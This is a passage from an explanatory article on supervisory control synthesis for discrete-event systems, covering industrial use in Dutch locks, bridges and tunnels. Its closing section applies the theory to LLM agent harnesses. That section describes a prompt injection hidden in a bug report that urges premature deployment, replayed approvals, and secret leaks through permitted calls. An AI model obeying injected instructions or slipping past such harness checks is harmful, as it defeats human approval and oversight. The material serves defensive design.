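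Goorden and Reniers can fix this when every controllable event is observable. For each unmarked state of the original plant, they record the events that lead from it to a state with a path to a marked state. They forbid any estimate containing an unmarked state with no such event left, run the standard algorithm on the estimates, and update the records. They repeat these steps until nothing changes, since one deletion can cause another, as in the standard algorithm.

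### Computing a maximal supervisor

The other classical approach is to keep the observability condition and look for a maximal supervisor, which may not be unique. Yin and Lafortune's *Synthesis of Maximally Permissive Supervisors for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2015) gives the first algorithm that finds a safe, nonblocking and maximal supervisor whenever one exists.

The algorithm builds a graph in which two kinds of nodes alternate. At the first kind, the supervisor uses its estimate of the plant's state to choose which events to allow. At the second, the plant produces the next observable event. The graph omits every choice that could lead to a forbidden state. In an example from Yin and Lafortune, the supervisor may allow either c1 or c2 after observing the event a, but not both, because c1 and c2 are unobservable and together could take the plant to a forbidden state.

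This graph represents all safe supervisors. A further reduction leaves a graph of all supervisors that are both safe and nonblocking, and the algorithm selects one of them. According to Goorden and Reniers, the last step removes livelocks by *unfolding* the graph, which means creating separate copies of an estimate so that the supervisor can decide differently on different visits to it.

Yin and Lafortune's earlier solutions were *greedy*, allowing as many events as possible at each decision. A greedy supervisor is maximal because no other supervisor can allow more at any step without having allowed less earlier. But allowing less now may permit much more later. For example, locking the hatch permits the machine to start. A greedy supervisor may also exclude something the designer needs.

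*On Maximal Permissiveness* therefore starts from a supervisor that already permits the necessary behaviour. The method checks whether that supervisor is maximal and, if not, computes a strictly more permissive one. It covers only safety requirements, so it doesn't ensure that the new supervisor is nonblocking.

### Forcing events without seeing the state

A supervisor that can force events still has a single most permissive solution if it observes every event. Tong and Cai show that this is no longer true when some events are unobservable. They consider supervisors that can force events but not forbid them, to isolate the effect of forcing.

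Suppose a machine may overheat without the supervisor noticing. A hot machine can explode, while a cool one can finish its job, and the supervisor can force either to halt. Forcing a halt prevents the explosion, but it also prevents a cool machine from finishing. No supervisor can therefore ensure both that hot machines never explode and that cool ones can always finish.

The relevant condition is *forcing consistency*. For each observation w, there must be one set F(w) of forcible events that works after every history s in pre(K) with P(s) = w:

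- If the plant can produce at least one event in F(w) after s, the events K permits there must be exactly those in F(w) that are possible.
- If it can produce none of them, K must permit every possible event.

Tong and Cai prove that, for a nonempty K, a forcing supervisor with L(S/G) = pre(K) exists if and only if K is forcing consistent. The theorem doesn't cover nonblocking.

Neither unions nor intersections preserve forcing consistency, so there may be several maximal supervisors. Intersections fail to preserve it even with full observation. For example, when a parcel arrives at the parcel office, a supervisor can prevent storage by forcing a return, or prevent a return by forcing storage, but it can't prevent both by forcing.

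Tong and Cai suggest checking the condition by testing every subset of forcible events for each estimate. With ten forcible events, there are 1,024 subsets per estimate. Tong and Cai leave efficient synthesis, and combining forcing with forbidding, to future work.

### Attacks on sensors and commands

A missing sensor hides the same events every time, but an attacker can decide which reports to change. Lin and colleagues model attacks on both communication channels:

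- On the sensor channel, the modeller lists the strings of events that the supervisor might receive in place of each real event. The attacker may delete, replace or add events. A modeller who knows nothing about the attacker can list every string of observable events.
- On the actuator channel, some controllable events are *attackable*. The attacker can allow them when the supervisor forbids them, and block them when the supervisor allows them.

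The plant's possible behavior now depends on the attack. The *large language* contains every history possible under at least one attack, and the *small language* contains only those possible under every attack.

The older existence conditions are then too weak. Lin and colleagues assume that every state of the plant can reach a mark, so this example uses the maintenance job with the restore event from Lost to Idle. Suppose the job's owner still wants to keep the backup and allows only (stage unstage)\*. This language is controllable, observable and Lm(G)-closed, but if an attacker can block unstage, the job can get stuck in Staged. Checking only that histories in the large language can reach a mark would miss this problem, because the large language still contains "stage unstage".

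Lin and colleagues therefore define nonblocking under attack by two requirements. Every history in the large language must have a marked continuation in that language, and any controllable event that can follow a history under one attack must be allowed under every attack. They prove that the second requirement holds exactly when the large and small languages are equal.

Their main theorem concerns a nonempty K ⊆ Lm(G). A supervisor that is nonblocking in this sense, and whose large language has K as its marked strings, exists if and only if K is Lm(G)-closed and meets two further conditions (CA stands for cyber-attacks and D for deterministic):

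- *CA-D-controllability*: no uncontrollable or attackable event leads out of pre(K), and no string in pre(K) contains an attackable controllable event.
- *CA-D-observability*: if an event stays in pre(K) after one history in pre(K) but leads out of it after another, no attack can make the two histories look the same.

CA-D-controllability requires that the supervised plant never reach a state where an attackable controllable event is possible. If such an event were possible after some history in pre(K), the first part of the condition would require K to permit it and the second would rule it out. If the attacker can tamper with unstage, the supervisor therefore has to forbid staging. If the attacker can tamper with stage, no suitable supervisor exists, because stage is possible from the start. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is restrictive but prove that their definition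 makes it necessary.

That definition requires more than a reliable path to a marked state. Suppose the attacker can tamper only with edit, which changes a staged upgrade and leaves the job in Staged. The job can still return to Idle through unstage, whatever the attacker does. But edit may be possible under one attack and not under another, so a supervisor that allows staging does not count as nonblocking.

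CA-D-observability has a similar effect on sensors. Suppose the owner installs a sensor that reports when the background program copies the backup, but an attacker can suppress the report. The histories "stage" and "stage copy" can then look the same to the supervisor again, so the condition fails for a language that permits delete only after the copy.

If a language meets all the conditions, a supervisor can enforce it using state estimates that take the possible attacks into account. The supervisor can either allow an event only if it is safe in every estimated state, or allow it if it is permitted in at least one. Lin and colleagues prove that both rules give the same decisions in this case. If the conditions fail, they suggest learning more about the attacker, which may shorten the lists of possible false reports, or restricting the plant further.

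## How far does synthesis scale, and where has it been used?

A plant with N components of k states each can have up to kᴺ combined states, so ten components of ten states each can have up to 10¹⁰. Engineers call this growth *state explosion*, and Wonham and colleagues report that it hampered attempts to apply the theory to industrial problems. The real number can be smaller, because components that share an event must take part in it together, which may rule out some combinations. But the sensors and motors of a bridge or a waterway lock often share no events. The model of one lock in the Dutch city of Tilburg has 6.0 × 10³² states, which would take about 2 × 10¹⁶ years to examine at a billion states per second.

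CIF needed less than a second for a lock model of this size, because binary decision diagrams describe many states at once. But the diagrams don't always stay small. Goorden, Moormann and colleagues report in *The Road Ahead for Supervisor Synthesis* that a bad order of variables can raise the computing time for the Tilburg lock from a few seconds to a few hours. Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues (2020) report in *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* that CIF could not compute a single supervisor for a road tunnel near Rotterdam with 1.87 × 10²²⁶ states. Much of the research on large systems is therefore about ways to divide the problem.

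### Supervisors that block each other

*Modular synthesis* computes a separate supervisor for each requirement. The supervisors run side by side, and an event can occur only if all of them allow it. Each supervisor can ignore components that share no events with its requirement, so it may need only a small part of the plant model.

Supervisors that are each nonblocking alone can block together. Suppose a backup program and a report program both need a database and a disk, each of which has a lock. The backup program takes the database lock and then the disk lock. The report program takes them in the opposite order. Each program releases both locks when it finishes, and the only marked state is the one in which neither program holds a lock. A supervisor can forbid a program to take a lock.

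One supervisor lets only one program at a time hold the database lock. It doesn't restrict the disk lock, so the backup program can always take that lock and finish, after which the report program can finish too. The supervisor is therefore nonblocking. A second supervisor does the same for the disk lock, and it is nonblocking because the report program can always take the database lock and finish.

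With both supervisors running, the backup program may take the database lock and the report program may then take the disk lock. In that state, the supervisors make these decisions:

| | Backup program takes the disk lock | Report program takes the database lock |
|---|---|---|
| Database supervisor | allowed | forbidden |
| Disk supervisor | forbidden | allowed |
| Both together | forbidden | forbidden |

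Neither program can continue or release its lock, so the system is deadlocked. A single supervisor computed from both requirements would avoid this by letting a program take its first lock only while the other held none.

The two supervisors conflict, in the sense defined earlier for languages, because they share this history but no completed string that continues it. A collection of supervisors is *nonconflicting* if the closed loop under all of them is nonblocking. If nonconflicting supervisors are each maximally permissive for their own requirement, together they are as permissive as a single supervisor for all the requirements. If supervisors conflict, an engineer can add a *coordinator*, an extra supervisor that removes the blocking. In the example, the coordinator would prevent a program from taking its first lock while the other program held one.

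Fokkink, Goorden and colleagues explain in *Supervisor Synthesis* that the local supervisors must all be able to reach a marked state at the same moment, not just each at some moment. Checking whether they conflict can require the search through combined states that modular synthesis was supposed to avoid.

### How hard it is to check for conflicts

Masopust, in *Complexity of Verifying Nonblockingness in Modular Supervisory Control*, gives exact results for this check. The automata are deterministic, and where there are several, each is nonblocking alone:

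| Automata to combine | Checking that the combination is nonblocking |
|---|---|
| One | NL-complete |
| At most k, for a fixed k | NL-complete |
| Any number, with no shared events | Unnecessary, because it always is |
| Any number, with exactly one shared event | NP-complete |
| Any number, with no restriction on shared events | PSPACE-complete |

NL contains the problems that a nondeterministic algorithm can solve with memory that grows only logarithmically with the size of the input. All of them have polynomial-time algorithms, and for a single automaton the check takes linear time. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these, and at least as hard as anything in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for them, and most experts believe that none exists.

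These results are consistent with the quadratic bound for the standard synthesis algorithm, because that bound is in terms of the number of combined states. Masopust measures the input by the size of the separate automata, which can be exponentially smaller. In principle, memory is less of a problem than time, because an algorithm can hold a few combined states at once, each stored as a list of local states, and recompute the rest as needed.

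Masopust proves that the unrestricted check is hard by starting from a problem already known to be hard, that of deciding whether some string takes several given automata all to marked states. The construction adds a shared event x that each automaton can produce only from its original marked states. It then marks every state except one, which a chosen automaton enters after x. That automaton can leave the unmarked state through a second x, so it is nonblocking alone, but none of the others can produce x twice. The combination gets stuck if x ever occurs, and x can occur exactly when a common string exists. A fast check for blocking would therefore give a fast solution to the original problem.

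The check is NP-complete even when the components share only one event. This case matters for some timed models, whose components share only the tick of a clock.

Synthesis faces similar limits. Rohloff and Lafortune (2005), in *PSPACE-completeness of modular supervisory control problems*, prove that deciding whether a supervisor exists that makes a modular system achieve a global specification is PSPACE-complete. Many related verification problems are also PSPACE-complete, even when every prefix of a permitted string is itself permitted, so dropping the marked states would not make them easy. Gohari and Wonham (2000), in *On the complexity of supervisory control design in the RW framework*, consider a plant with m components running at the same time and a requirement that is the intersection of n specifications. They show that a polynomial-time algorithm is very unlikely if the number of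 either components or specifications can grow. They conclude that, in general, one must construct a state space whose size is exponential in m + n.

All of these results concern the worst case. Masopust mentions tests by Robi Malik in which a program that handled states one at a time, without special data structures, checked several practical systems with 100 million states on standard computers. If the experts are right, the theorems rule out a method that is fast on every system, but methods that exploit the structure of a particular system may still be fast.

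### Leaving out events without losing the dead ends

An *abstraction* replaces a component with a simpler model that omits the events no other component needs. It can easily omit too much and hide blocking. If another component shares only the event delete with the original maintenance job, the job appears from outside to produce delete any number of times. A model with one marked state and a delete loop would generate the same strings and be nonblocking, although the real job can end up in Lost.

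A safe abstraction has to include both possible outcomes of the delete event, a state from which the job can still finish and a dead end. This makes the abstraction nondeterministic, so nonblocking has to be checked on states instead of strings.

Su, van Schuppen and Rooda, in *Supervisor Synthesis based on Abstractions of Nondeterministic Automata*, construct abstractions of this kind. Their abstraction adds at most one state, which represents hidden dead ends, and usually leaves out many others. If a supervisor uses only the visible events and is nonblocking with the abstraction, it is also nonblocking with the full plant. The converse holds if, wherever a visible event is possible, the plant needs at least one visible event to reach a marked state. Without this condition, the abstraction may appear to block when the plant doesn't, and the engineer could miss a usable supervisor.

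To save memory, the algorithm simplifies one component, combines the result with the next, simplifies again, and continues until it has included them all. At each step it keeps only the events that the remaining components or the supervisor will need, so it never builds the full combination. This saves less memory when the components share most of their events, because the algorithm can then hide few of them.

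Feng and colleagues give conditions under which small abstractions preserve nonblocking and the resulting group of supervisors is still maximally permissive. A history by Wonham, Cai and Rudie mentions a demonstration on a production cell, a standard test problem with about 10⁸ states. It also describes a drawback of hierarchical control, in which a high-level supervisor manages a simplified model of the plant. If that model lacks information, the real plant's behavior is more restricted than the model predicts. Adding the missing details can make the high-level model larger than the original.

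*Compositional verification* uses abstraction to look for conflicts between existing supervisors. Fokkink and colleagues describe a method that simplifies the local supervisors step by step into one small automaton, which is blocking if and only if the originals block together. If it is blocking, it can be used to work out how to prevent the blocking, and reversing the simplifications gives a coordinator for the original system.

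Another approach, *state tree structures*, arranges the states in layers and uses decision diagrams to represent the control rules. Wonham and colleagues compare this to storing the number 123 as three digits instead of 123 separate strokes. Su and colleagues credit the approach with handling systems of 10²⁴ states, but note that it computes one central supervisor and assumes the supervisor sees every event.

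### Dividing the Tilburg lock

The Eindhoven researchers behind CIF mostly use *multilevel synthesis*, which arranges groups of components in a tree and computes a supervisor for each group. To choose the groups, they make a *design structure matrix*, a table that records which components appear in the same requirements. A clustering algorithm then reorders the rows and columns so that closely connected components are next to each other. For the Tilburg lock, the resulting groups correspond to recognisable parts such as gates, traffic lights and water levelling systems.

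The way engineers write the requirements has a large effect. One requirement for the lock allows a gate to open only if the gate and the water levelling system on the other side are closed and the water on both sides of the gate is level. This requirement mentions many components and forces them all into one group, so the researchers divided it into 13 smaller requirements that together mean the same thing. They also divided large components into smaller ones and gave special treatment to the stop buttons, which affect nearly everything else.

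| Method | States in all supervisors together |
|---|---|
| One supervisor | 6.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Multilevel synthesis | 1.8 × 10²³ |
| With 358 requirements instead of 142 | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| With 51 components instead of 35 | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| With both changes | 2.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| With both changes and separate stop buttons | 7.7 × 10⁸ |

The matrix also exposed a mistake in the requirements. The lock has four similar stop buttons, but the row for one differed from the others. Engineers had copied several requirements and forgotten to change the button's name. Synthesis would not have detected this error, because it takes the requirements as given.

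Components with links across the whole system, such as the stop buttons, are called *buses*. Treating a component as a bus can increase the total number of states. *Supervisory control synthesis for multilevel DES with local buses* (Baubekova, Goorden and colleagues, 2025) reports that on part of a production cell, treating one robot arm as a bus for the whole model raised the total from 18,118 to 125,880. Allowing further buses within smaller groups reduced it to 5,089. On a training version of a factory production line, the paper's method needs 50 supervisors with 7,393 states in total, whereas a single supervisor has 2.2 × 10²⁵ states.

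These totals leave out checking for conflicts between supervisors. Baubekova and colleagues note that the local supervisors together are sure to be nonblocking if the requirements are prefix-closed, but otherwise engineers still have to verify it. Multilevel synthesis produced supervisors for the Rotterdam tunnel in about 220 seconds, but CIF and Supremica both ran out of memory when the researchers tried to check them for conflicts, so the supervisors might still block one another. The memory limit was four gigabytes, and a larger computer might have completed the check.

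### Plants that need no synthesis

For some plants, the requirements themselves already form a nonblocking supervisor. Goorden and colleagues give conditions that an engineer can check without exploring the combined states. Leaving out some technical details, they are:

- The components share no events.
- Each component has a marked state and can get from any of its states to any other.
- Each requirement allows a controllable event only when certain sensors are in certain states, and no event has more than one requirement.

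A sensor here is a component whose events are all uncontrollable. Further rules restrict the form of the conditions so that each condition can be satisfied.

In outline, the proof starts with any component that is not in a marked state. By the second condition, that component has a path to one. If a requirement forbids the next event on the path, the sensors can change until the requirement allows it, without any other component having to move. Repeating this brings the component to a marked state, and the same argument then works for the others. The requirements never forbid an uncontrollable event, so a supervisor can enforce them without changes. Since the supervisor forbids only what the requirements forbid, it is also maximally permissive.

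The argument relies on sensors that can change freely. In the model, the sensor that detects a closed gate can switch on even if the motor never runs, whereas in a real lock the gate has to move first. Goorden and colleagues acknowledge the problem and cite earlier research showing that a supervisor can avoid deadlock in a model without these physical links and still deadlock on the real machine. An engineer can add the links by combining the motor and its sensor into one component, but this component has controllable events, so it no longer counts as a sensor.

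A relaxed version of the conditions therefore lets requirements refer to any component. The engineer draws a *dependency graph*, with an arrow from each component that a requirement restricts to every component that the requirement mentions. If the graph has no cycles, including arrows from a component to itself, synthesis is still unnecessary. Components that depend on nothing can reach all their states, so components that depend only on those can too, and so on through the graph.

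The backup and report programs form a cycle, because each one's access to a lock depends on what the other is doing. A cycle can cause blocking but doesn't always, so the engineer has to check. Synthesis can then leave out every component that isn't part of a cycle and doesn't depend on one, directly or indirectly.

This was enough to make synthesis work for the tunnel, cutting the model from 492 components and 1,668 requirements to 157 components and 1,312 requirements. The reduced model has 1.48 × 10⁸⁷ states, and CIF computed a single supervisor for it in 19.4 seconds. For the training production line, the method replaced a 370-second computation with five small ones, the largest of which had 512 states and took less than a second.

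On the production line, synthesis added no restrictions to those the engineers had already written. According to Goorden and colleagues, the same was true of earlier case studies on a waterway lock and on a combined lock and bridge. The large state counts show that the tools can handle models of real equipment and confirm that those models are nonblocking. They are weaker evidence that synthesis finds subtle traps engineers would have missed, since these cases had none.

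### From simulation to a working bridge

Much of the industrial work comes from a project with Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency responsible for main roads and waterways. Its bridges, tunnels and locks suit the theory well because the agency already has strict rules for writing requirements and because controllable and uncontrollable events are easy to tell apart. A controller can withhold a signal to a motor but cannot stop a sensor from reporting.

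The projects have reached different stages:

| System | Size of the model or installation | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Lock in Tilburg | 6.0 × 10³² states | Controller ran in an experimental set-up |
| Algera complex | A lock, a bridge and two storm surge barriers | Simulation |
| Prinses Marijke complex | Two locks and a floodgate | Real controller connected to a simulated plant |
| First Heinenoord tunnel, near Rotterdam | 1.87 × 10²²⁶ states | Validation of the supervisor before a planned renovation |
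| Oisterwijksebaan bridge, Tilburg | A rotating bridge | Operation of the real bridge |

Connecting real control hardware to a simulated plant can reveal timing or communication problems that a simulation of the model alone would miss, but it doesn't test the actual gates and motors. The Oisterwijksebaan bridge is the strongest case in the table because its controller operated the physical bridge.

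That controller ran on a safety PLC, an industrial computer with extra functions to detect faults in its own hardware. The engineers automatically split the synthesized supervisor into a safety part and a regular part, then generated the controller's code from them. *Synthesized fault-tolerant supervisory controllers, with an application to a rotating bridge* (2021) presents the project as evidence that synthesis is now powerful enough for practical use. The project shows that the whole process can work, but one bridge is too few to tell how often it would succeed or how its cost compares with that of ordinary programming.

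Faults have to be modelled explicitly. For the Algera bridge, researchers described how the components behave before and after particular faults and gave the supervisor different requirements for each case. Because these faults were modelled in advance, the supervisor lets the bridge continue operating if one of a pair of stop signs fails, and continue in a limited way if one of a pair of barriers gets stuck closed.

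Wonham and colleagues mention two applications outside the Dutch waterways, a commercial design for a telephone directory service and a patient support system for an MRI scanner. The MRI model has over six billion states, and they regard it as an impressive demonstration of synthesis compared with trial-and-error design. Fokkink and colleagues add driver assistance systems and theme park vehicles.

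Lithography machines, which print the patterns on computer chips, are a harder case. Goorden and colleagues say that some examples do not easily fit their conditions, including a model of how these machines move wafers. In the CIF timings, the simplified wafer scanner also took much longer than the road bridge. Industry is still interested, and TNO-ESI's *Successful collaboration with RWS* mentions a joint project with VDL-ETG and ASML, which makes lithography machines.

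The clearest case of adoption is at Rijkswaterstaat, which will use synthesis as standard in renovations of movable bridges and locks, according to IO+'s *Synthesis-Based Engineering for bridge and lock renovations* (March 2025). The agency will use it to improve the control requirements before inviting bids. Companies will receive the models with the tender documents, but they will still write the control software themselves rather than have it generated automatically.

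The decision followed pilot projects that included swing bridges at Den Oever and the Stevinsluis lock. Rijkswaterstaat also consulted 19 companies in 2024, and most responded positively. Harry Lammeretz, a program manager at the agency, expects the method to shorten the design process, partly because operators can see a simulation of the bridge or lock early. TNO-ESI lists code generation among the possibilities the agency is still exploring.

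### Why adoption has stayed limited

Researchers disagree about the main obstacle to industrial use. Wonham and colleagues wrote in 2018 that realistic industrial applications were still few, and that engineers had tested relatively few proposals on hardware in a commercial setting. They blamed engineers' lack of experience with automata and, more seriously, the lack of industrial-strength software suited to engineering design. The 2021 paper on the rotating bridge instead names scale as a main reason, saying that synthesis could not handle industrial problems until computers and algorithms recently improved.

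The tunnel supports both explanations. Existing methods failed on the full model, so scale was an obstacle. But the solution also depended on engineers who had written the requirements in a particular form and knew which parts they could leave out. In December 2025, Baubekova and colleagues still described high memory demand as a limit on large systems.

Even when synthesis finishes, the result may not help the engineer much. If a requirement contains an error, the supervisor may forbid everything, and the engineer needs to know why. An adapted algorithm can record a cause for each state it removes, but *The Road Ahead for Supervisor Synthesis* notes that there are often many causes, so a useful tool would have to select the informative ones. The paper also calls for clearer interfaces and better training for system engineers.

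Another problem appears when engineers turn the supervisor into a controller, which has to choose one of the events the supervisor allows. In the version of the maintenance job with editing, a controller that always chose edit would never return the job to Idle.

Engineers can look for two further properties to prevent such problems. *Finite response* means that the controller cannot trigger events forever and always reaches a *stable* state, in which it has nothing more to trigger. *Confluence* means that it reaches the same stable state whichever permitted events it chooses. The Eindhoven researchers have conditions that guarantee both properties, but they consider these conditions stricter than necessary. Even together, the two properties don't guarantee a return to a marked state, because a stable state need not be marked, although a plant's marked states are usually stable. *The Road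 Ahead for Supervisor Synthesis* therefore lists stronger guarantees of progress among the remaining research problems.

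## How would a nonblocking supervisor be put around an AI agent?

Most current AI agents consist of a large language model (LLM) connected to tools, such as a command line, an email account or a deployment service. The LLM writes a request to use a tool, and the ordinary software around it, called the *harness*, carries out the request and returns the result as text. The harness can refuse a request, but it cannot control what the tool returns.

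This gives the division into controllable and uncontrollable events. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, map the theory onto an agent as follows:

| Supervisory control | AI agent |
|---|---|
| Controllable events | The agent's tool calls, messages and memory writes |
| Uncontrollable events | Tool results, judgments, human decisions, incoming messages, incidents |
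| Marked states | The task is done, the agent has stopped without acting, or a human has taken over |
| Forbidden states | An operational hazard, such as a release that went live during a freeze |

If an agent ran the maintenance job, the events stage, unstage, delete and restart would be tool calls, and ok and fail would be results. Some commercial software already has a place to attach a supervisor. In its 2025 documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic describes hooks, which are commands that run before or after a tool call. A hook that runs before the call can block it. One that runs afterward can report an error to the model but can't block the call, because the tool has already run.

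Gu and Zhu's marked states are final, meaning that any event in a marked state leads to another marked state. Their agent is therefore more like the earlier program with three endings than the maintenance job. Like that program, it can be nonblocking even when its only remaining option is to hand the task to a human.

### Supervising agent programs

Researchers applied the theory to agents before LLM agents existed. *On Supervising Agents in Situation-Determined ConGolog* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Muise, 2012) uses one program to describe everything an agent might do and a second to describe which behavior is acceptable. Both are written in ConGolog, a language whose programs can leave choices open. In one example, a babysitter can keep a child indoors but cannot keep the child clean in a wet garden, so if the child must not get muddy, the babysitter has to forbid going out.

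In a longer example, an agent picks up objects, uses each one any number of times, repairs it if it breaks, and finally discards it. The supervisor must ensure that each object breaks at most once, but breaking is uncontrollable, so it has to forbid any further use of a repaired object. The agent can then only discard the object. Cai's printer, which was allowed to break down only once, had the same problem.

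A ConGolog program can have infinitely many states, so one can't always compute the supervisor in advance by deleting states. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that a unique most permissive supervisor still exists, although it may allow nothing. While the agent runs, their method checks before each controllable action whether some sequence of uncontrollable actions could follow and violate the requirement.

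This check can still lead the agent into a dead end. Suppose the agent can take a first step, then a second, after which something harmful may happen that nobody can prevent. The check allows the first step because the agent still has to choose the second. It then blocks the second step, which leaves the agent stuck. To avoid this, the method also searches for a complete permitted run before each action.

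This definition covers only those uncontrollable actions after which the agent's own program can still finish, so it can miss irreversible failures. If a programmer wrote the maintenance job so that it could not finish after fail, the definition would leave out fail and allow delete. This is the same mistake as trimming the plant before synthesis. To avoid it, the programmer can let the agent's program end after fail and exclude that ending in the supervisor's program.

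*Hierarchical Agent Supervision* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2018) reduces the computation by first computing a supervisor for a simpler model, then working out the details of each permitted action separately. In its example, an express shipment has to travel from a warehouse to a café without delay. The supervisor forbids one road because it leads to a place where bad weather or road maintenance may hold up the shipment. The simpler model contains only major routes and a single "deliver" action, which stands for unloading the shipment and getting a signature. Under certain conditions, the method's result allows exactly the same complete runs as a supervisor computed from the detailed model.

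One condition is that an action in the simple model must be as controllable as the steps that implement it. If two high-level actions begin with the same step, and an uncontrollable event then determines which of them occurs, no supervisor can allow one and forbid the other. A harness designer would violate this condition by treating "deploy successfully" and "deploy and break the website" as two tool calls, one of which the harness could refuse.

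In both papers, the agent is a program whose possible actions the designer knows. But nobody can list everything an LLM might request, especially if an attacker has influenced what it reads. Gu and Zhu therefore model the workflow and the tools, and assume the LLM may propose anything at any time.

### Approvals that can be used only once

Gu and Zhu's main example is an agent that releases software. It plans a patch for a bug, runs tests and a security scan, gets a human's approval, and then deploys the patch. An attacker could hide an instruction to deploy immediately in the bug's description, which is a form of *prompt injection*. Telling the LLM never to deploy without approval offers limited protection, because that rule is text in the same context as the attacker's instruction.

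The harness therefore tracks approvals outside the LLM, in a *Petri net*. A Petri net consists of *places*, which hold tokens, and *transitions*. A transition is *enabled* if each of its input places holds enough tokens. When it fires, it removes those tokens and adds tokens to its output places. (Gu and Zhu call the tokens marks, because "token" also means a unit of text that an LLM processes. These marks are unrelated to marked states.) The state of the net is the number of tokens in each place, and the transitions are its events, so a net with finitely many reachable states describes an automaton.

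A token can stand for an approval, a unit of budget, a piece of evidence or the ability to use a tool. When an action requires a token, the designer decides whether the action spends it or only tests for it and puts it back. Suppose each human approval adds one token to a place called Approved. If deploying spends the token, each approval covers one deployment, but if it only tests for the token, an attacker can replay the request and deploy any number of times on one approval.

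When deploying spends the token,

tokens in Approved = initial tokens + approvals − deployments.

A place cannot hold a negative number of tokens, so the number of deployments never exceeds the number of approvals plus the initial tokens. This follows from the structure of the net, without a search through its states, and holds for any number of approvals. A finite automaton can enforce the rule only up to a fixed number of unused approvals. After n unused approvals it must allow n deployments and no more, so it needs a different state for each n.

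Tokens can also carry data. If the approval token contains a cryptographic hash of the patch the human approved, and deployment requires a patch with the same hash, the agent can't use the approval for a different patch.

These places do not make the agent nonblocking, because it may use up its budget before reaching a marked state. They are also not enough if an uncontrollable event can cancel a condition that held when the agent acted. For example, an incident may freeze all releases after a rollout has begun. Gu and Zhu therefore compute the largest safe recoverable set, K↑, from the reachable states of the net. This requires a finite number of reachable states, and including data in the tokens can increase that number exponentially.

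### Four checks on each request

When the LLM requests a tool call, the harness makes four checks:

1. The *interface* translates the request into a controllable transition of the net that belongs to this agent. The agent cannot issue the reviewer's approval, for example.
2. The *validator* checks whatever the net does not represent, such as whether the recipient of a message is on a list of permitted recipients.
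3. The net determines whether the transition is enabled.
4. The supervisor determines whether the transition is permitted.

The harness executes the call only if it passes all four checks. Otherwise, the LLM receives an error and may try again, which takes another model call. If the LLM follows the hidden instruction and requests deployment before the review, the request fails the third check because Approved is empty. The attacker cannot bypass this check by rewording the instruction, because the check uses only the transition and the net's current state.

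When a tool result, a human decision or an incident arrives, the harness fires the corresponding uncontrollable transition. If the event matches no enabled transition, the net may no longer describe the real system, so the harness stops accepting requests and alerts a human.

The net and the supervisor do not check content, so an attacker could still get the agent to deploy a patch with a backdoor if a reviewer approved it, or to leak a secret in the arguments of a permitted call. Gu and Zhu leave such cases to the validator, which they do not analyse, and to the workflow's tests and reviews.

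*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) focuses on the arguments of tool calls. It also uses a Petri net with permissions that an action can use up, but each permission fixes the sensitive arguments or where their values must come from. If a user asks the agent to pay $100 to a particular company, a call to pay somebody else the same amount fails, even though it uses the right tool. A second payment to the company also fails, because the first used up the permission. If it is unclear whether a call went through, ToolFence keeps the permission reserved until somebody establishes what happened.

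An enabled call can still be unsafe because of what may happen next. In the maintenance job, delete is enabled in Staged, but a restart may fail later. The fourth check accounts for this because it uses the supervisor built from K↑.

Other monitors also follow an agent's history but have no model of what its tools can do. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, start from rules about the order of events, such as requiring approval before a refund. Their monitor treats a rule as permanently violated only if every possible continuation would violate it, including continuations that the tools can't produce. If a rule required a successful restart after every deletion, the monitor would not treat it as permanently violated even in Lost, because a later ok would satisfy it. If a rule prohibited fail, the monitor would detect the violation only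 after the restart had failed. The advantage is that nobody has to build a model of the plant.

### The release agent

Gu and Zhu test their synthesis method on a net with 20 places and 18 transitions that models an agent releasing a patch. The agent plans the patch, then runs the tests and the security scan in either order. If the patch passes a judgment, the agent requests a review. Once the patch is approved, the agent can start a rollout, which takes time to finish. An incident can freeze all releases at any point. The only forbidden states are those in which a release went live during a freeze. A run reaches a marked state when the release goes live safely, when the patch fails the judgment or the review, or when the agent aborts a rollout.

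The researchers compute a supervisor for each of five versions of this system. In the table, K* is the largest set of safe states that no uncontrollable event leaves. K↑ adds the requirement that a marked state remain reachable.

| Version | Reachable states | K* | K↑ | States reachable under the supervisor | Can a release go live? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The supervisor can stop a rollout from finishing | 27 | 26 | 22 | 20 | No |
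| 2. Version 1, and the agent can abort a rollout during a freeze | 28 | 27 | 25 | 20 | No |
| 3. Version 2, and a freeze can end | 30 | 28 | 28 | 28 | Yes |
| 4. Version 3, but a rollout finishes by itself | 30 | 26 | 24 | 20 | No |
| 5. Version 4, with a separate publishing step | 32 | 30 | 30 | 30 | Yes |

In version 1, a freeze lasts forever, so the run can never end if an incident occurs while the agent has an unused approval or a rollout in progress. An incident can follow any approval, so the supervisor forbids every approval. It can do this only because all five versions unrealistically treat the judgment and the review as controllable.

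In version 2, the abort action can end a rollout that a freeze has interrupted. It doesn't help an agent with an unused approval, so the supervisor still forbids approval. In version 3, the agent can keep the approval until the freeze ends.

Version 4 is more realistic. Once a rollout has started, the deployment infrastructure finishes it without any further request from the agent, so the harness has nothing to refuse. The deletion algorithm finds that the supervisor can no longer allow a rollout:

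- Two of the 30 states are forbidden. In both, a release went live during a freeze, which may or may not have ended since.
- If a rollout is in progress during a freeze, it may finish and lead to a forbidden state. Test (a) deletes this state.
- If a rollout is in progress and there is no freeze, an incident leads to the state just deleted. Test (a) deletes this state too, which leaves the 26 states in K*.
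- An agent with an approval can no longer start a rollout, so its run can't end. Test (b) deletes the two states with an unspent approval, one with a freeze and one without. The remaining 24 states are K↑.

The agent can no longer reach the four of these 24 states that contain a live release or an aborted rollout, which leaves the 20 in the table. No safe supervisor, even a blocking one, can allow a deployment here, because the states with a rollout in progress are already outside K*.

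The abort action does not solve this problem, because the supervisor can only allow it, and the rollout may finish first. If abort were forcible in Reniers and Cai's sense, the supervisor could trigger it as soon as an incident occurred and could then allow rollouts again. The infrastructure would have to guarantee that an abort always stopped a rollout in time.

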